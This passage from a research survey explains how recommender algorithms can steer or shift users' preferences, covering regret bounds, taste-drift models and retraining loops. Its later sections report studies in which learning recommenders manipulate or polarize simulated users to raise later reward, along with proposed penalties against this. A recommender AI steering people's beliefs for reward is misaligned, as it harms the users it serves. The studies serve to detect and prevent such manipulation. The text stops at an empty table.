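The algorithm starts by bringing the user to the uniform memory. It shows the same k items for one memory horizon, until they fill most of the user's memory, and then always shows the k items with the smallest shares. Repeating the same k items first leaves all the others almost equally unfamiliar, so none of them later has to compete with a much more familiar item in the same menu. Their shares then rise together, and none gets stuck near zero.

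Next, the site has to keep the memory near uniform while it learns the scores. If an item's share of the memory is below 1/n, the site assumes the lowest score that the scale bounds allow, which makes MenuDist give the item more menu time. If the share is above 1/n, it assumes the highest score allowed. The errors in these guesses push the memory back towards uniform, and the site can also use them to estimate the scores. For example, if the site assumed a score of 0.010 and aimed for 1% of picks, but the user picked the item 1.2% of the time, the better estimate is 0.012, up to a scale factor common to all items.

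In the main stage, the site chooses a target near the user's current memory and aims for it over a batch of rounds. The batch is somewhat longer than the memory horizon, so the whole memory has time to reach the target. The site uses the average rewards in the batch to choose the direction of the next target. Whenever the memory has moved too far for the estimated scores to be reliable, the site aims for the current memory instead, which keeps the memory in place while the site estimates the scores again.

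The regret has two main parts, ignoring constants and logarithms:

- A run contains about T/H batches. Gradient descent over that many steps has a regret of about √(T/H) batches, or √(TH) rounds.
- Each estimate rests on about H picks, so its error is about 1/√H. Over the whole run, this costs T/√H.

In terms of c, the total is T^(1/2 + c/2) + T^(1 − c/2). The two terms are equal at c = 1/2, where the regret is of order T^(3/4). Regret is higher with a shorter memory, because it leaves too few picks for accurate measurement, and with a longer one, because it takes too long to change.

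| c | Memory horizon in a million rounds | Regret against the EIRD set | Regret against the smoothed simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32 | T^0.94 | T^0.875 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | T^0.875 | T^0.75 |
| 3/4 | 31,600 | T^0.81 | T^0.875 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | T^0.75 | No guarantee |

The two regret columns use different benchmarks, so a smaller exponent does not by itself mean a larger reward. The best distribution in the EIRD set may give a profitable item a share of about 1/n, while the best one in the smoothed simplex may give it a share close to 1.

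### How easily a site can steer

Agarwal and Brown suggest that a site might get users with scale-bounded preferences to choose the most rewarding item almost every time. If a user forgets and likes what is familiar, the model supports the stronger claim that a site can steer them almost anywhere, and later somewhere else.

Suppose a viewer has a discount factor of 0.99, scores each of 100 clips at 0.001 plus 0.999 times its share of memory, and has only ever picked cooking and stunts. The site wants the viewer to watch news, so it shows news in every menu, along with the four clips that have the smallest shares of memory. The viewer has never picked any of these five clips, so the chance of picking news starts at 20%. After the viewer picks news once, it has 1% of memory and the chance of picking it again is about 73%. Once news has 10% of memory, the chance is 96%. On average, news fills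 95% of memory after a little over 300 picks, or about six days at 50 picks a day.

The viewer's long history with cooking gives no protection, because the site leaves cooking out. It could then replace news with chess in the same way. In each round, the viewer makes a real choice among five clips, and no single menu is unusual.

This calculation assumes that the site already knows which clip it wants. The theorem covers the harder task of finding a profitable distribution while rewards change adversarially. Its conditions are far from practical because λ must be at least T^(−c/4) times a polynomial in n. Even without the polynomial, λ = 0.001 and c = 1/2 require 10²⁴ rounds. The regret bound also contains a factor of n⁴, so with 100 items the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 10³² rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a site could learn optimal steering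 within a person's lifetime, although crude steering, as in the news example, requires hardly any learning.

### When only the last few picks matter

The methods above rely on the user's memory changing slowly. If the horizon stays fixed while the run gets longer, their guarantees do not become sublinear. For scale-bounded preferences, Agarwal and Brown offer a simpler algorithm called EXP-φ, which uses the same menus as the news example. It keeps one item in every menu for a long batch of rounds and fills the other places in each round with the items that have the smallest shares. The promoted item's share then rises towards its corner of the smoothed simplex. At the end of the batch, EXP-φ passes the average reward to EXP3, which treats each item as a bandit arm and chooses the next item to promote.

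This method never estimates the scores, so the preferences need not be smooth. Its regret is of order T^(5/6). To see where this rate comes from, let α be the tolerated error per round:

- The proof uses 1/α² memory horizons for one trial of an item, so that the transition from the previous item has little effect on the average.
- It repeats the trial 1/α² times to average out chance, which makes a batch about 1/α⁴ horizons long.
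- For a fixed horizon, EXP3 then has a regret of about √T/α², and the tolerated errors add αT.

These two amounts are equal when α is T^(−1/6), and each is then T^(5/6).

The main drawback is the assumption that the distribution of rewards changes at most once per batch, when each batch lasts about T^(2/3) · H rounds. With a million rounds and a horizon of 20, a batch lasts about 200,000 rounds, or 11 years at 50 picks a day. The site would complete only five batches, far too few to compare 100 items. An advertising boycott that begins and ends within a few months would break the assumption.

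The smoothed simplex is also smaller here, because φ is now 3λk³σ⁶. In the earlier example with menus of five, φ would be about 4.3, but it cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not apply. The score floor must also be at least σ²k/n. These conditions are easier to meet with small menus and scores that follow familiarity exactly. With menus of two, 1,000 items, σ = 1 and λ = 0.002, φ is 0.048.

Agarwal and Brown prove that without scale-bounded preferences, even the EIRD set is too ambitious a benchmark for very short memories, those with discount factors below 1/2. At these discount factors, the latest pick outweighs all earlier ones combined, so the memory vector records the order of the user's picks as well as how often the user picked each item. With γ = 1/4 and 100 items, their construction makes the scores depend on roughly the last three picks, so there are about a million sequences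 to learn.

In this example, menus have 50 places and only item 1 earns a reward. After each sequence of picks, item 1 and 48 randomly chosen items score 1/51, while all others score 1. The best menu contains item 1, the 48 weak items and one strong item, and gives item 1 a 1% chance. Every other menu that contains item 1 has at least two strong items, which lowers that chance to at most 0.67%. The site can't identify the weak items for a sequence until it has observed the user after that sequence, and new sequences keep occurring. For a number of rounds that grows faster than any power of n, every algorithm has regret proportional to T.

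The benchmark earns only 0.01 per round, so the amounts at stake are small. The construction also works only if changing a pick with very little weight in memory sharply changes the scores. It rules out a general guarantee for smooth preferences, but gives little reason to think that ordinary users with short memories are hard to steer.

### Self-sustaining habits that are hard to find

A site might aim to compete with every self-sustaining distribution, meaning every distribution v that lies in its own IRD set. When the user's memory is such a v, the site can choose menus that produce v again. If preferences are smooth and the memory is long, v is approximately stable once the site reaches it. A distribution outside its own IRD set cannot last, so the self-sustaining distributions are a natural limit on what a site could aim for.

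Agarwal and Brown prove that finding the best of them is NP-hard in general, even if the site knows the preference model and the rewards never change. Their proof encodes the maximum independent set problem, which is the problem of finding the largest group of points in a network in which no two are linked. Each item except item 1 represents a point, and only item 1 earns a reward. An item is in the group if its share of memory is at least 1/n. If no two members are linked, item 1's score rises with the size of the group. If any two are linked, item 1 gets the lowest possible score.

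Take 100 points, menus of five and a score floor of 1/6. A group of 20 unlinked items lets the site sustain a share of 33% for item 1, and a group of 40 raises this to 43%. If any two members are linked, the limit is 20%. A site that could always find the best sustainable share could therefore find the largest independent set. (The paper prints a different score floor, which does not give its own formula for these shares. A floor of 1/(k + 1) does.)

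The result is that no efficient algorithm can closely approximate the best share for every preference model, unless NP is contained in RP. RP is a class of problems that efficient randomized algorithms can solve with a limited chance of missing a "yes" answer. Most researchers doubt that it contains NP, but the question is still open. Agarwal and Brown take the theorem as strong evidence that going beyond the EIRD set requires special assumptions, such as scale-bounded preferences. But the preference model in the proof violates the smoothness condition, because item 1's score jumps as soon as another item's share crosses 1/n. The theorem also concerns the worst possible preference model, and a site may find a very profitable habit without finding the best one.

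### Steering as a control problem

In *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, William Brown, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden treat the user's memory as the state of a system that the site controls through its menus. In a Stackelberg problem, a leader acts first and anticipates how a follower will respond. The framework also applies to pricing for a customer who has stocks of goods at home, and to repeated games against an opponent who is learning.

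The central condition is local controllability. Let y be the current state and d its distance from the edge of the set of allowed states. A system is locally controllable at level ρ if, from any y, the controller can reach any state within a distance of ρ · d in one round. The controller can therefore keep the state where it is or move it slightly in any direction, although the steps may become very short near the edge. Under the strong version of the condition, the controller can reach any allowed state within a fixed distance of y, even near the edge.

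This makes the control problem much simpler. An ordinary optimization method chooses a sequence of nearby states as though it could move between them freely, and the controller looks up the action that moves the system to each next state. If the controller knows how the system responds and sees the whole loss function after each round, its regret over T rounds is of order √T.

For menus, the memory moves a fraction θ of the way towards the distribution of the user's picks in each round, so θ is the counterpart of 1 − γ. The reward depends on the user's current pick, but the algorithm treats it as if it depended on the memory. The resulting error is small because the algorithm moves the memory slowly. The regret is of order √(T/θ) against the EIRD set and √(T/(θλφ)) against the smoothed simplex. With λ = 0.001 and φ = 0.045, the second bound is about 150 times the first, because the site is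 guaranteed only very small steps.

The framework also shows that, at every memory inside either benchmark set, the recommender can choose menus that keep the memory where it is or move it slightly in any direction. The paper extends the √T guarantee to any other convex set of item distributions with this property.

The regret bound improves from T^(3/4) to √T because the problem is easier. The paper assumes known preferences and full feedback, and it updates the memory using the probabilities of the user's picks instead of the picks themselves, so chance doesn't affect the memory. Actual picks would add a random disturbance each round. For a fixed horizon, the total size of these disturbances would grow in proportion to T, and so would the paper's regret bounds. Bandit feedback alone raises the general bound to T^(3/4), even if the controller knows exactly how the system responds.

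### Faster rates without menus

Researchers have achieved √T regret with bandit feedback in a related model, the linear bandit with memory, introduced in *Linear Bandits with Memory* (Clerici et al., 2023). Each round, the learner chooses an action described by a list of features, and the last m actions affect the next one's reward. In the simplest case, where the actions have no features in common, an action's expected reward is multiplied by (1 + s) raised to some power, where s is the number of times the action occurred in the last m rounds. Three recent uses cut the reward to a quarter if the power is −1 and quadruple it if the power is 1. In either case, a learner that always takes the best immediate reward can have linear regret, even if it knows all the parameters.

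The standard solution is to learn a good block of actions and repeat it. The first m actions of each block put the memory into a known state, and the learner uses the rewards from the remaining L. Over T rounds, this preparation loses about mT/(m + L) in reward, so longer blocks lose less. But in the original analysis, the reward lost while learning a good block grew as L · √T, and the best choice of L gave a total loss of order T^(3/4).

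In *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*, presented at ICML 2026, Heesang Ann and colleagues kept the algorithm and improved the analysis. They treated each block as a single decision, because the learner commits to the whole block before it sees any of the rewards. The block length no longer multiplies the √T term, so blocks can be about √T long and the total regret falls to order √T. They also used a new algorithm to prove a √T rate for rewards that are not linear in the features, such as clicks.

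A memory that ends after m rounds differs from the menu model's discounted memory, in which old picks fade but never disappear. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies a model whose memory is closer to the menu model's. Actions move a hidden state, and their influence shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. Very old actions therefore matter so little that the learner can ignore them and use blocks again. The earlier method, which explored first and then committed to a plan, had regret of order T^(2/3). The new one revises its plan after every block and reduces the regret to order √T.

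Two differences keep these results from carrying over to menus. First, rewards in these models are stochastic, meaning they follow a fixed rule plus random noise, so data from early blocks stay useful. That may not be true when rewards are adversarial. Second, the learner in these models chooses the actions that enter memory. *Bellman-Centric Learning* relies on this when it treats the most recent actions as a state that changes in a known, deterministic way. A recommender chooses only the menu. The user's pick is random and depends on preferences that the site has to learn, and it changes the memory even if the site was aiming for a different one.

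As of December 2026, no published result appears to achieve √T regret for menus with unknown preferences, bandit feedback and adversarial rewards, or to prove that it is impossible.

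## Other models of how recommendations change preferences

In the menu-and-memory model, an item's score may rise or fall with its share of the user's past picks. Most other models of a single user fix the direction of this change in advance. They also replace the menu with a single item per round, which the user consumes, and a rule determines how this changes the user's liking for it.

### Biased assimilation

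Dean and Morgenstern describe a user's taste, p, and each item, q, by lists of numbers. For films, one number might measure how much the user likes comedy, or how much comedy the film contains. Every list has length 1, so it amounts to a direction in space. The user's affinity for an item is the product p · q, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After the user consumes item q, the taste becomes

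p + η · (p · q) · q, rescaled to length 1

where η is the step size. The taste moves towards items that the user likes and away from items that the user dislikes, and stronger feelings cause larger moves. This is called biased assimilation. Jan Hązła and colleagues had earlier used the rule to study how opinions polarize when everyone sees the same content.

If the site repeats one item, the rule has an exact solution. Split the taste into a part along q and a part at right angles to it. Each showing multiplies the first part by 1 + η and leaves the second unchanged, and rescaling does not affect their ratio. The affinity after t rounds, aₜ, therefore satisfies

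1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) · (1/a₀² − 1)

The exponent is −t in the published proposition but −2t in its proof. With a starting affinity of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the affinity is about 0.74 after 25 rounds and above 0.99 after 50. For a user who starts at −0.1, the values are the same but negative, so the user ends up disliking the item almost as much as the model allows.

This is why maximizing affinity is nearly trivial. In the example, the total shortfall from perfect affinity is about 18, however long the run lasts. If the user's taste is unknown, the site can start with two items that point in roughly opposite directions, provided the user likes one and dislikes the other. It shows one of them for a number of rounds proportional to log T, adds up the noisy ratings, and switches to the other item if the sum is negative. Starting with the wrong item does little harm, because each showing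 pushes the user's taste towards the other one. The total regret grows only as log T.

The effect on a population depends on whether the site personalizes. If everyone sees the same item, users split into those who love it and those who hate it. If each of 1,000 users instead keeps seeing whichever of 20 items is closest to their taste, and likes it at least slightly, at most 20 tastes remain in the end. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of local variety "mode collapse".

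### Keeping tastes where they started

Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose a different reward, p₀ · pₜ, which measures how close the user's current taste is to the starting one. Repeating the closest item does badly by this measure. If that item is 30° from the starting taste, the taste converges to the item and the reward settles at 0.87. The site then loses 0.13 per round, so its regret is linear.

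A mixture can do better. Suppose the site has two items, 30° to either side of the starting taste, and picks one at random each round with equal probability. Before rescaling, an average round multiplies the part of the taste along the starting direction by 1 + 0.75η and the sideways part by 1 + 0.25η, so sideways drift tends to shrink relative to the part along the starting direction. If the items are 60° to either side, the two factors swap and sideways drift grows. The user's taste ends up at right angles to where it started, with an affinity of 0.87 for one item and −0.87 for the other. With two such items, the method works only if both are within 45° of the starting taste.

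In general, if the site shows item qᵢ with probability αᵢ, the taste tends towards the leading eigenvector of the matrix Σ αᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ, the direction that this matrix stretches most. The site needs probabilities that make p₀ this direction, and the available items must be rich enough to allow it. First, p₀ has to be a sum of items with positive weights wᵢ, where any disliked item counts in reverse. Second, the sum must rely mainly on items close to p₀. It is enough that every item in the mixture satisfies

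wᵢ · Σⱼ |qᵢ · qⱼ| ≤ |qᵢ · p₀|

where the sum runs over all items in the mixture, including i itself.

The regret is then logarithmic in T if the user's step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t and no two items in the mixture have a negative product. With a constant step size, the taste never settles, because each new item moves it again. The theorem also requires very small steps. For the 30° example over 10,000 rounds, a constant in the proof may be as large as 175, in which case a guarantee that holds with 95% probability requires a step size below one ten-millionth. Such a user's tastes would hardly change in 10,000 rounds, whatever the site showed.

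The site also has to know the user's starting taste, but every item it shows to learn that taste also changes it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that exact ratings of varied enough items determine the starting taste locally, meaning that no other taste close to it would produce the same ratings. They leave an algorithm for noisy ratings to future work. Unlike objectives that combine a penalty on preference shifts with another goal, theirs does not reward enjoyment or a new interest that the user is glad to have.

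### Exposure without liking

Biased assimilation makes a disliked item more disliked with each showing, whereas the mere-exposure effect implies that the user comes to like it more. In the version that Curmei and colleagues simulate, the user's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each item shown, whether or not the user likes it. With a fraction of 0.1, a user who starts with an affinity of −0.1 reaches about 0.92 after 25 showings. Under biased assimilation with a step size of 0.1, the same user would reach −0.74.

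Curmei and colleagues also model hedonic adaptation, the tendency of satisfaction to return to a baseline. In their model, a user's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way back to a baseline in every round. Suppose each round moves the taste by 10% of its distance from the item and 1% of its distance from the baseline. If the site repeats one item, the taste settles at a mixture of about 91% item and 9% baseline. If the site then stops recommending and only the pull towards the baseline remains, half of the change disappears in about 69 rounds.

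Both of these rules keep tastes within bounds. Curmei and colleagues criticize an earlier model in which repeated recommendations make a user's interest grow without limit, which they consider implausible. They also simulated a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's taste has just moved. For users who follow the mere-exposure rule, this recommender got higher ratings and more varied consumption than a standard method. A site could therefore do well on engagement and diversity by deliberately moving its users' tastes.

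### Boredom and recovery

In satiation models, repetition lowers an item's appeal and rest restores it. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) gives each item a satiation level s, which starts at zero. An item's reward is b − c · s, where b is its reward when fresh and c sets how much satiation lowers the reward. After each round, s becomes g · (s + 1) if the site recommended the item and g · s if it did not, where g is between 0 and 1. The full model adds random noise to s.

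With b = 10, c = 3 and g = 0.5, the first play earns 10, the second 8.5 and the third 7.75, and further repeats approach 7. Each play earns about 9 if the site alternates between two such songs, and about 9.6 if it rotates among three.

This example also shows a limit of item distributions as a benchmark, which is that they specify how often each song is played but not the order. Playing each song half the time earns about 9 per round if the songs strictly alternate, 8.5 if a coin toss chooses each one, and little more than 7 if they are played in two long blocks. The best single item is an even weaker benchmark, since a site that alternates has negative regret against it. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) makes the same objection to using standard adversarial bandit algorithms for items whose appeal recovers with time.

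After a long history, satiation s equals g/(1 − g) times the song's share in a discounted memory vector with factor g. A rebounding user therefore resembles a user in the menu model who forgets and whose score for an item falls as it becomes familiar. The main differences are that the site chooses the song for a rebounding user, and that boredom lowers the reward instead of the chance that the user picks the song.

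When all items have the same parameters, the site can play whichever song currently has the highest reward. This greedy rule cycles through the songs, and Liu and colleagues prove that it is optimal. When the parameters differ, it can be worth letting a favourite recover for longer, and finding the best sequence is slow. With five items and 30 rounds, computing the full plan took 1,610 seconds, while planning up to 15 rounds at a time took under 2 seconds and earned a similar reward.

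If the site doesn't know the parameters, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues plays each song repeatedly to learn how fast the user gets bored. In a run of a million rounds with five songs, it plays each song about 2,000 times in a row before it starts planning. Its regret, measured over short windows, is of order T^(2/3). The benchmark for each window starts from the satiation the site has already caused, so this measure doesn't include the lasting effects of earlier mistakes.

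Immorlica's *Recharging Bandits* describes a model with a simpler memory, in which an item's expected reward depends only on the time since its last play. The reward drops to zero with each play and then recovers, with each round adding no more than the one before. Under this condition, the greedy rule earns at least half of the best possible total. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) gives an example of how badly the rule can fail without it. One item earns 0.01 if its last play was one round ago and 1 if it was two or more rounds ago, so the second round adds far more than the first. The other item always earns 0. Over 1,000 rounds, the greedy rule always plays the first item and earns about 11, while alternating between the two items earns 500.

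Finding the best schedule is NP-hard for general recharging rewards, even when the site knows them. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, give an efficient method that earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible reward over long runs. The previous guarantee for one item per round was 25%. Their method solves an easier version of the problem to find an ideal waiting time for almost every item, then builds a schedule that comes close to those times. They also give a version that learns the rewards and has sublinear regret relative to this method, but it may still earn much less than the best schedule.

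Some human data fit the idea that people benefit from variety. In the comics experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants who saw the five series in rotation gave ratings totalling 316.5 out of 450 on average, compared with 301.6 for those who saw them in blocks. In the rotation group, 78% said the sequence had captured their preferences well, compared with 63% in the block group. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Daily comics readers, however, preferred blocks, which neither satiation model predicts.

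### Systems that retrain on picks they caused

Real recommenders change along with their users. Sites regularly retrain them on users' recent picks, some of which earlier recommendations caused, and each user's picks affect what other users see.

Early simulations suggested that this loop makes users behave more alike. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users and measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under perfect recommendations. When they trained each system only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained in every round, the overlap rose above that level and kept growing, but the items did not become correspondingly more useful. Users who gained less from the recommendations generally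 had more overlap with their nearest neighbour. Each user's tastes were fixed throughout, so only behaviour converged, and similar choices are therefore not evidence that preferences have changed.

Other studies reported a "diversity paradox", in which recommendations broaden what each person consumes while concentrating total demand on fewer items. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported this for Amazon purchases. Four months later, the same group largely withdrew the claim that recommendations broaden what each person consumes.

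The newer study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), used purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The researchers trained and tested eight recommenders on the first six months of data, then simulated two years with monthly retraining. For each pick, a simulated user either chose from the recommender's list of 20 items or chose independently. The probability of using the list, called the adoption rate, was 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Independent choices came from a mixture of generally popular items, items from the user's past and items new to the user.

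The researchers measured concentration by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items have equal counts and approaches 1 if a few items have nearly all of them. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had spread their listening more evenly, which resembled the first half of the paradox. On Amazon, this effect was mild, but total demand became much more concentrated. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for total purchases rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. The overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled for three of the eight recommenders, while the overlap between users' listening on Last.fm rose by at most 15%.

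Following the same users over time showed that individual consumption became more concentrated month by month at every adoption rate, although users with high adoption rates started from a more even spread. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity comes from comparing adoption rates only at the end of the run.

Their evidence does not show that recommendations caused the narrowing. The pattern also held at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignored the recommender. The rule for independent choices favours popular and familiar items, so it may narrow consumption by itself.

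The measure also covers only items the user has already bought. A customer who has bought coffee ten times and nothing else has a Gini coefficient of 0, the most even value possible. If they then buy one new product, the coefficient rises to 0.41, which counts as a loss of diversity. The coefficient can also be low without any exploration. Barlacchi and colleagues note that SpectralCF evened out listening on Last.fm mostly by shifting attention among artists users already played.

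### Telling the models apart

Ordinary viewing records fit several of these models. If someone watches more and more cooking clips, their taste may have changed, or the site may simply be showing them more cooking. To tell the explanations apart, a site would have to randomly vary how often it shows an item and how long it then withholds it, and afterwards measure how much people like the item. The last column of the table gives the result that would most clearly support each model.

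| Model | What it remembers | What the site shows | Direction of drift | Can it be undone? | Distinguishing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu and memory | Each item's share of past picks | A menu | Either, depending on the scores | Very slowly with equal weights, much faster with forgetting | Items shown but not picked have no effect on later choices |
| Biased assimilation | Current taste | One item | Reinforces likes and dislikes | Yes, by way of other items the user likes | Repeating a mildly disliked item makes it more disliked |
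| Mere exposure with adaptation | Current taste and a baseline | One item | Towards whatever the site shows, then back | Yes, without any action by the site | Repeating a mildly disliked item makes it liked, and the effect fades |
| Rebounding satiation | A satiation level for each item | One item | Reverses | Yes, by resting the item | After equal rests, an item with more recent plays is less enjoyable |
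| Recharging | Time since each item's last play | One item, or several that the site chooses | Reverses | Yes, by resting the item | After equal rests, the number of earlier plays makes no difference |
| Retraining loop | All users' recorded picks | A ranked list | Usually reinforces popular items | Yes, if only behaviour has changed | Picks return to their old pattern when the site switches recommendations off |

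## Why a recommender may learn to change its users

The models so far describe how recommendations can change what people like or choose, but not why a site would push its users in a particular direction. Often nobody decides to do so. If a site always shows the same two clips, a few chance picks can determine which one a viewer ends up watching. In other cases, a learning algorithm gets more reward from users whose tastes have changed, so it learns to change them, although no engineer asked it to. Designers may also want to influence users, as when a publisher pays a shop to promote its books.

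*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a randomized experiment in which a short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and engagement was still higher weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, learned this from their response to the campaign, and showed them more from then on. If so, the campaign changed what these users were shown but may not have changed their tastes.

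### When a less-liked item pays off later

Suppose a site shows a viewer one video in each of two rounds, and its reward is the number of minutes watched. The viewer watches 5 minutes of any cooking clip and 4 minutes of the first episode of a drama. After one episode, they care about the story and watch 8 minutes of the next.

| First video | Second video | Minutes watched | Minutes if tastes had stayed the same |
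|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooking | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 |
| Cooking | Drama | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9 |
| Drama | Cooking | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 |
| Drama | Drama | 4 + 8 = 12 | 8 |

A recommender that maximizes only the minutes from the next video shows cooking twice. One that maximizes total minutes shows the drama twice, giving up a minute in the first round to gain three in the second. It would do the same if it valued second-round minutes at anything more than a third of first-round minutes. The reward doesn't include the viewer's tastes, but the recommender changes them because doing so raises the total.

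The next-video recommender isn't directly rewarded for creating a taste for the drama, but it can still reinforce one. If it shows the first episode once as an experiment, the drama becomes the better choice in every later round, and the recommender keeps showing it.

Many long-horizon recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a sequence of actions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a system usually counts each click according to the user's tastes at the time, so it can raise its total by moving the user to tastes that produce more clicks. In the paper's example, showing conspiracy theories to a man named Bob scores −100 the first time, because he dislikes them, and +100 each time after that, because he has come to believe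 them. Over three or more rounds, the highest total comes from always showing them.

The same numbers could apply to a change that Bob would welcome, such as learning to enjoy a difficult subject. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story can reverse people's judgement of the influence, even when the mathematics stays the same. So the incentive alone doesn't show whether the change wrongs the user.

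Agarwal and Brown's algorithm for users who forget does this kind of steering by design, moving the user's memory towards whichever item distributions yield higher rewards. In most commercial systems, steering would have to emerge from training.

### How retraining can reveal a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a recommender rewarded only for the next click can still learn to change its users if another process selects among the trained systems. In the paper, an incentive is hidden if a behaviour would improve a system's performance but the system learns as if it would not. Changing the training procedure can reveal the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

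In their simplest test with rewards, a learner plays a game against its own previous move, choosing between actions traditionally called "cooperate" and "defect".

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 per round, while always cooperating averages 0. Cooperating corresponds to showing the drama first. A learner trained only on the current reward should defect, and the ordinary learners in the experiment almost always did.

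The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with altered copies of the best 20%. Learners that had cooperated entered the next round in a better position, so they scored higher and the procedure copied them. In large populations, cooperation often took over, although each learner was still trained to maximize only the current reward.

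Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, sometimes cooperated without copying, even when the researchers set it to ignore all future rewards. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Because the learner rarely changed its action, its previous action was usually the same as its current one, and the algorithm credited the current action with a reward that came from the previous one.

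Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which seeing an article made a user more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less. The recommenders were trained to predict clicks. With the copying step, their accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with copying had changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers built drift into the simulation, so interests would have changed even without copying, and the result concerns only the additional drift.

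Ordinary product testing might have a similar effect. Suppose engineers train ten recommenders to predict the next click, try each on a separate group of users for two months, and keep the one with the most clicks at the end. A version that happened to make its users easier to please would have an advantage. In the drama example, a test that ended after one video would favour cooking, but a test that covered both videos would favour the drama. Krueger and colleagues did not study human engineers, so this is an inference from their results.

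The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates recommenders among groups of users, so that when one recommender changes a group, a different recommender gets the benefit. Context swapping nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in most of the simple tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### User tampering in a simulated news feed

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses the term "user tampering" for influence on users that a recommender learns because it increases later reward. Under the paper's definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition is broad enough to cover the drama example, even if the viewer is glad to have found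 the series.

Their simulation (an early version dates from 2021) had five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each of 30 rounds, the recommender offered an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earned a reward of 1 if the user clicked. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Drawing on studies of political polarization, the researchers assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

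At the start, showing this user a right-wing article therefore lost the recommender 0.3 clicks on average, but it increased the clicks that left-wing articles would get later. A recommender trained with Q-learning learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the rounds testing their responses, showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whom the simulation did not allow it to polarize. It followed the same pattern with partisan users it had not encountered in training.

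However, a much cruder strategy earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for ten rounds, then always chose the source that had earned the most clicks per recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training repeatedly led to the manipulative policy even though a safer one earned nearly as much. A platform might therefore lose little by avoiding manipulative policies. The crude strategy still has some influence on users, since about a third of its random articles come from the side opposed to a partisan user.

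The polarizing effect was an assumption of the simulation, so the experiment shows that an algorithm can find and use such an effect, not that real news readers respond this way. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), extended the idea to designers who want to influence users. Its simulated recommenders earned rewards for shifting users' political beliefs. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that platforms do this.

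### Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a four-step method for checking a recommender's influence before a site deploys it.

1. A neural network learns from past menus and picks to estimate each user's current preferences. It is trained so that these preferences, combined with an assumed rule for how people choose, predict the next pick.
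2. The network simulates the user's future under the candidate recommender. It predicts a pick, adds it to the history and updates the preferences, over and over.
3. It does the same under a reference recommender that chooses items at random. The researchers call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".
4. Training penalizes the candidate if the items picked under it suit the user's new preferences much better than they suit the reference preferences.

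The researchers used the user's initial preferences as an additional reference. Let r be the score of the picks by the user's changed preferences, r₀ their score by the initial preferences, and rₙ their score by the natural ones. With a weight of one third on each penalty, the objective is

r − (r − r₀)/3 − (r − rₙ)/3 = (r + r₀ + rₙ)/3

The penalized recommender therefore looks for items that score well by all three sets of preferences.

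The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes shifted towards what they expected the site to offer. Users with particular tastes also chose more consistently, which made them more profitable. The table gives the recommenders' average total scores when the researchers trained and evaluated them on the simulation's true rules.

| Recommender | By changed preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
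|---|---|---|---|
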